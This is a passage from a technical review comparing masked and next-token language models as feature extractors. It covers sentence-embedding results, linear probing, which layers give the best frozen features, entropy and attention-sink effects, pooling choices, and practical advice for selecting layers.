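### Why converted next-token models score so well

Next-token models converted to produce sentence vectors often rank highest, although masked models score higher in matched comparisons. Okada, Sugimoto and colleagues traced this to the amount of pretraining in *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026). They trained masked and next-token models with 0.5 and 1 billion weights on 10 or 20 billion tokens of Japanese or English, then gave both kinds two-way attention and the same contrastive training. The masked model had the higher average score in all four comparisons (54.8 against 52.9 for English at 1 billion weights). An existing next-token model pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens scored 57.6 after the same contrastive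 training.

A converted model trained on about 100 billion tokens did as well as one trained on 18 trillion, so the amount of text cannot be the whole explanation. The quality of the text seems to matter too.

In this study, the masked model was already ahead after a quarter of the first pretraining stage, whereas in the 610-million-weight comparison the next-token model was ahead with that little pretraining. Later training may explain the conflict. Okada and colleagues used about 44 million pairs of matching texts, while the other study used at most 32,000 examples per fine-tuning run, and that much extra training could make up for a masked model's slow start. Okada and colleagues' two models also differ in details of the attention step, so the objective alone doesn't explain the gap between them.

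### Do next-token models represent tokens poorly?

Next-token models did as well as masked models at labelling names, although they should do badly at labelling individual tokens if their top layers represent neither side of a sentence well, as Voita and colleagues suggested in 2019.

Question answering also scores individual tokens, those at the start and end of the answer, but next-token models did far worse there. They seem to have trouble relating parts of a text to each other in both directions, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues suggest that finding names needs less of this. However, all fifteen models in the basic comparison averaged between 92.0 and 92.9 on names, which leaves little room for any difference to show. Fine-tuning may also have restored details that the top layers had made hard to read.

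In *LLM2Vec*, BehnamGhader and colleagues froze their models and fitted linear classifiers for parts of speech, short phrases and names. With left-to-right attention only, next-token models with 1.3 to 7 billion weights already beat DeBERTa-v3-large on all three tasks. DeBERTa-v3-large was the strongest two-way model of the time, but it was trained to detect replaced tokens rather than fill in hidden ones, so this is not a direct test against MLM. The result shows that word-level categories can be easy for a linear classifier to recover from a next-token model, but not that next-token prediction is the better objective, because the next-token models are also much larger and were trained on more text. Masked next-token training raised the scores further, by 4 to 5 per cent on phrases.

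### Fine-tuned scores and linear separability

The 38 models' scores do not measure how linearly separable their features are, because fine-tuning can untangle classes that pretraining left tangled, as it did with BERT's parts of speech. In the next-token models, fine-tuning also changes which tokens each position can attend to.

Fine-tuning can hide part of the difference between pretraining methods, as it did with the French medical models. On one classification task, fine-tuned F1 was 67.4 for the model with the next-token phase and 63.4 for the one trained only with masking. With frozen weights and a linear probe, the scores were 39.9 and 32.8, so the gap grew from 4 points to 7. Touchent and de la Clergerie also inserted an invented medical fact into documents and had a classifier detect it from the frozen vector of the start token. The classifier was right 62.2 per cent of the time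 with the next-token phase and 51.6 per cent without it, where chance is 50. They think next-token prediction helps here because it trains every position, while masking trains only a few.

Both models ended their training with the masked objective, so these probes compare two ways of training a masked model, not masked features with next-token features. That second comparison would require fitting linear probes to the fifteen matched models, whose weights Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues have released.

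## Which layer gives the most useful features

Anyone who uses a frozen model has to choose which layer to take features from, and most people use the last one. Several large comparisons suggest that this lowers accuracy by a few points. They differ on which layer is best, mainly because that depends on the task and on pooling, the step that turns a text's many hidden states into one vector.

### Middle layers against the last

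In *Layer by Layer* (2025), Skean, Arefin and colleagues tested each layer of several frozen models on 32 tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a public benchmark for vectors that represent whole texts. The tasks include classifying texts, clustering them and judging how similar two sentences are. The models included BERT, the next-token families Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average gain ranged from 2 to 16 per cent, and the best layer was often near the middle of the network.

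The best of twelve layers can never score below the last, so comparing the two slightly favours the intermediate layers. If all twelve were equally good and each score had independent noise with a standard deviation of one point, the highest score would exceed the last layer's by about 1.6 points on average. The real bias is smaller, because the layers share their test examples and the scores average over many tasks. It cannot explain a gain of 16 per cent, but the gains near 2 per cent are less certain.

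### Matrix-based entropy

To see what changes between layers, Skean's team measured how widely the token vectors of one text spread out. Put the vectors in the rows of a matrix $Z$ and let $\lambda_i$ be the eigenvalues of $K = ZZ^\top$, the table of all their dot products. The matrix-based entropy, in the version the team mostly used, is

$$
S(Z) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\lambda_i}{\operatorname{tr} K}
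$$

Each $p_i$ is the share of the total squared length that lies along one direction. Entropy is high when many directions have similar shares and zero when all the squared length lies along one direction. Two tokens in two dimensions are enough to show this.

| Token vectors | Eigenvalues | Shares | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 |
| (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) | 1.6 and 0.4 | 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.72 |
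| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 | 0 |
| (10, 0) and (0, 1) | 100 and 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.08 |

In BERT's base model, entropy stayed high at every layer. In a Pythia model with 410 million weights, it dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered. Mamba's curve was flatter than Pythia's. Skean and colleagues argue that BERT processes the whole text at once, so it has less need to discard information, whereas a left-to-right model filters its input in its middle layers.

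The second comparison used image models. AIM, which predicts an image patch by patch in order, had the same dip in entropy and was most accurate at its intermediate layers. Four other networks kept improving up to the last layer. Two of those, BEiT and MAE, learn by filling in hidden patches, but the other two do not. The comparison therefore separates next-patch prediction from the other training methods, but does not isolate the effect of masking.

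The last row of the table matters for interpreting the dip. Its two vectors point in the same directions as those in the first row, yet the entropy is close to zero because one vector is ten times as long. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, found that this happens in next-token models. In the middle layers, the vector of the token that opens the text grows by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Let $M$ be its squared length, $R$ the sum of the other tokens' squared lengths, and $\alpha$ a number between 0 and 1 for how closely the others align with it. They prove that the largest share is at least

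$$
p_1 \ge \frac{c + \alpha}{c + 1}, \qquad c = \frac{M}{R}
$$

With $c = 100$ and $\alpha = 0$, as in the table, the bound is 0.99. Removing the step that inflates this vector in Llama 3 8B kept entropy at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of letting it fall to 0.02.

The dip therefore mostly reflects one token and is little evidence of how far apart the other tokens' vectors lie. BERT's steadier curve may mean only that no single token dominates its middle layers. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues still think the compression helps classification. Measuring probe accuracy before and after removing the oversized vector would test this directly.

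### Pooling moves the best layer

In *Reading Between the Layers*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026) probed 25 models with 66 to 581 million weights on 13 datasets. The tasks were classification, comparing two sentences, rating their similarity, and multiple-choice questions. They found the best-scoring layer for each of 617 combinations of model, dataset, pooling method and probe type.

| Source of the text's vector | Results | Best layer in first third | In middle third | In last third |
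|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 144 | 61.1% | 9.7% | 29.2% |
| Start token | 244 | 11.1% | 22.1% | 66.8% |
| Last token | 150 | 33.3% | 28.0% | 38.7% |
| Averages of two sentences, combined | 79 | 22.8% | 38.0% | 39.2% |

All 144 results with averaging come from classification, while the start-token results cover every type of task, so the rows differ in more than pooling. But the published counts show that the difference between pooling methods remains within classification alone. Of the 143 classification results that used the start or last token, 23 per cent peaked in the first third and 67 per cent in the last.

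The behaviour of visible and masked words in BERT suggests why the best layer differs between averaged word vectors and the start token. Tasks such as finding the topic of a news story depend largely on which words occur, and word identity is easiest to read in the early layers, so averaging the word vectors there works well. The start token, which most users of BERT read, has to collect its information from context, as [MASK] does, so its separability also rises with depth.

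Performance that peaks at an early layer can still be high. Batra and colleagues also compared pooling methods for the same model, dataset and probe, using each method's best layer. On classification, averaging the token vectors beat using the start token in 96.3 per cent of 107 pairs, by 8.3 points on average.

### Whether masked encoders peak late

Batra and colleagues report that masked encoders peak in the late-middle layers. Across all 399 encoder results, the median best layer was at 73 per cent of the depth, or about layer 9 of 12. That figure combines different tasks and pooling methods, and about half of the results used the start token.

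Their appendix splits the results by training objective, which gives a different pattern. For encoders trained with plain MLM, the median best layer for classification with averaged tokens was at 32 per cent of the depth, about layer 4 of 12. In 87.5 per cent of these 56 results, some layer in the first third came within a point of the best. When the same kind of model was used to rate sentence similarity, this was true of only 3.1 per cent of results. None of the similarity results used averaging, so pooling may also account for part of the difference.

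"Late-middle" is therefore an average over patterns that differ a lot, and it is a poor guide for someone who averages BERT's tokens to classify texts. T5 and two related fill-in models peak even earlier. When their tokens were averaged for classification, the best layer was always in the first third, and the last layer scored 29.5 points below the best on average. Models trained with a fill-in objective can evidently have their best layers at very different depths.

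### Next-token models

The same study does not show whether masked or next-token training gives better features for classification, because it tested its four small left-to-right transformers, among them GPT-2 and a Pythia model, only on multiple-choice questions. Batra and colleagues explain that they did this because left-to-right attention rules out a symmetric encoding of sentence pairs. That reason does not apply to classifying single sentences, where the comparison would have been most useful.

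Even the multiple-choice results are hard to interpret. Half of the 48 results used the first token of the text, which in a left-to-right model receives no information from later words. All layers should therefore do about equally badly in these, and in all 24 cases an early layer did come within a point of the best layer.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues fitted linear probes to every layer of frozen next-token models, using film-review sentiment and multiple-choice questions, and accuracy peaked between 25 and 75 per cent of the depth. They also repeated Skean's 32 tasks on larger next-token models, where the middle layers beat the early and late ones by 10 to 20 per cent. When they instead applied the model's own output step to each layer to predict the next token, predictions improved all the way to the last layer. When larger models answered multiple-choice questions through that output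 step, they barely improved until 40 to 60 per cent of the depth, then improved quickly.

Two later papers agree that the last layer is rarely the best, but differ on which layer is. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) covers Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. In every model, an intermediate layer beat the last when the probe read the vector just after a normalisation step inside the layer. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that scores on most types of task rise, fall in the middle layers and rise again near the top, usually peaking in the last few layers. The drop in the middle layers is nearly the opposite of Queipo-de-Llano's result. The advice to avoid the last layer by default is therefore better supported than the advice to use the middle one.

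### The geometry of 31 models

Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, compared model families without using probes. At each layer they found the main directions along which the vectors of different texts vary, and they treated the sequence of layers as a path. On average, the path bent most sharply at 56 per cent of the depth in 13 encoders, 89 per cent in 12 next-token models adapted to produce text vectors, and 78 per cent in 6 ordinary next-token models.

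They also counted how many of a text's 20 nearest neighbours stayed the same from one layer to the next. In both groups of next-token models, the neighbourhoods became more stable in the last layers, whereas in the encoders they changed at a nearly constant rate. This supports Skean's finding that the two kinds of model are organised differently across their layers.

Few encoders are close to their average, however. Their sharpest bends range from 8 to 99 per cent of the depth, and only four of the 13 fall between 40 and 70 per cent. Three of these encoders started from the same BERT base model, but their bends are at 11, 50 and 77 per cent. Masked pretraining cannot explain that spread. The later training, which taught them to give similar texts similar vectors, is a more likely cause.

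Pooling is another factor. Jiang's team pooled each model's output using the method its developer recommends. Going by the developers' documentation, five of the encoders use the start token and eight average their tokens. The five bend at 77 per cent of the model's depth or later, and the eight at 67 per cent or earlier. Batra's results point in the same direction, although the two studies measure different things. Jiang and colleagues give no task scores for individual layers, so a sharp bend need not mark the most useful layer. They also tested only models that others had trained further, not BERT itself.

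### Choosing a layer without labels

Finding the best layer normally takes labelled examples. Batra and colleagues propose a score, the Stable Geometry Index, that needs only the vectors of unlabelled texts. For each layer $\ell$ it adds four terms:

$$
G_\ell = R_\ell + C_\ell + S_\ell + P_\ell
$$

The capacity term $C_\ell$ carries the most weight in practice. It grows with the effective rank, the number of directions the vectors really use. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of text vectors and $\pi_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, the effective rank is

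$$
e = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \pi_i \ln \pi_i\Big)
$$

Effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the normalized singular values, is 1.89 for the vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, just under the maximum of 2. It resembles matrix-based entropy, but here it describes the vectors of many texts, while Skean's measure on BERT and Pythia described the tokens within a single text. A layer can therefore score low on one measure and high on the other.

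$R_\ell$ is higher for layers whose singular values depart from a smooth power law. $S_\ell$ is higher for layers in which no direction is almost empty and each text has neighbours on many sides. $P_\ell$ gives mildly more weight to deeper layers. Before rescaling, it is proportional to $d^4(1-d)$, where $d$ is the layer's relative depth, and it is largest at $d = 0.8$.

Over 383 results for encoders, the score compares with other choices as follows.

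| Choice of layer | Gain over last layer (points) | Picked the best layer | Picked one of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 0 | 23.5% | 38.9% |
| Highest effective rank | 0.45 | 23.8% | 42.8% |
| Stable Geometry Index | 1.20 | 28.5% | 51.7% |
| Best layer, known from labels | 3.00 | 100% | 100% |

The index recovers 40 per cent of the possible gain of 3.00 points. Its share of the real gain may be higher, because the 3.00 points come from a layer chosen with hindsight and so include some luck, which a choice made without labels cannot exploit. But Batra and colleagues compared versions of the formula on the same 383 results, which favours the version they kept. Tests on four larger models gave gains between 0.89 and 5.11 points, but covered only 57 results.

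The gain was 2.48 points with averaged tokens and 0.58 with the start token, as expected if the last layer does worst with averaged tokens. For the start token, a weighted mixture of all layers, trained with labels, scored 68.3, below the last layer alone (69.2) and the layer chosen by the index (69.7). In the 2019 probing study by Nelson Liu's team, such mixtures beat the best single layer on most tasks. Those tasks mostly concerned individual words, but nobody has shown whether that explains the difference.

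### Why the last layer falls behind

The last layer serves the training objective most directly. In a next-token model, the last-layer state after "The old" mostly has to distinguish "clock" from "man" and "house", which is little help in deciding whether the whole text is a complaint. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in roughly the last 15 per cent of the layers, attention narrows to particular nearby positions and the tokens' vectors become similar in length. They interpret this as preparation for choosing an exact token.

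The information a classifier needs may still be present after all this but be hard to find among larger differences, as in the example with "call" and "meet".

In a masked model, token reconstruction in the top layers would restore information about word identity that had weakened in the middle layers. The results for averaged tokens fit this loosely, since they often peaked in the first third of the layers, sometimes in the last third, and seldom in between. However, those results come from many models, some of which had further training on sentence similarity.

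BEiT and MAE show that a masked model's top layers need not specialise in the pretraining task. MAE reconstructs pixels with a separate decoder, which may keep its encoder's last layer from specialising, but BEiT has no such decoder.

Layers can also be compared by how well they predict brain activity, a task language models were not built for. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared models' hidden states with brain scans of people reading, listening or watching. Intermediate layers generally predicted brain activity better than the final ones. This is only a tendency, because the studies used different stimuli and methods, and in some models the match kept improving with depth.

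### What to do in practice

With labelled examples, the simplest approach is to run the texts through the model once, save the vectors from every layer, and fit a linear probe to each, which takes little extra computation. The layer should be chosen on validation data and the final score measured on separate test data. The pooling method should be chosen the same way, because it made a difference of 8.3 points on classification, compared with an average gap of 3.00 points between the best layer and the last.

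Combining several layers can work better than picking one. In *Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations*, Batra, Gumber and colleagues (2026) used labels to choose four complementary layers, then concatenated the layers' vectors as input to a linear classifier. The table shows average accuracy on seven classification datasets with frozen weights. ModernBERT is a 22-layer masked model from 2024.

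| Model | Last layer | Last four layers | Four chosen layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 67.6 | 70.1 | 73.3 |
| ModernBERT | 54.3 | 56.3 | 64.9 |

The last four layers give the classifier as many inputs as the chosen four, so the extra inputs alone do not explain the gain. Careful selection may not explain much of it either. On a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, ModernBERT scored 79.2 with its last four layers, 94.5 with the chosen four and 93.9 with four picked at random. Most of the gain on that dataset came from including layers outside the last four.

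When no labels are available for comparing layers, a layer about a third of the way up is a reasonable first choice for classification with averaged tokens from a masked model. Stopping there also saves about two thirds of the computation. For the start token, a layer in the last third is safer. In a next-token model, a layer from the middle to just below the top will probably give better features than the last, unless the task is to predict tokens.

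Models trained further to produce sentence vectors are different, because that training usually acts on the last layer through one particular pooling method. In Batra's 42 results for such models, the median best layer was 92 per cent of the way through the network, so the developer's recommended settings are a sensible default.
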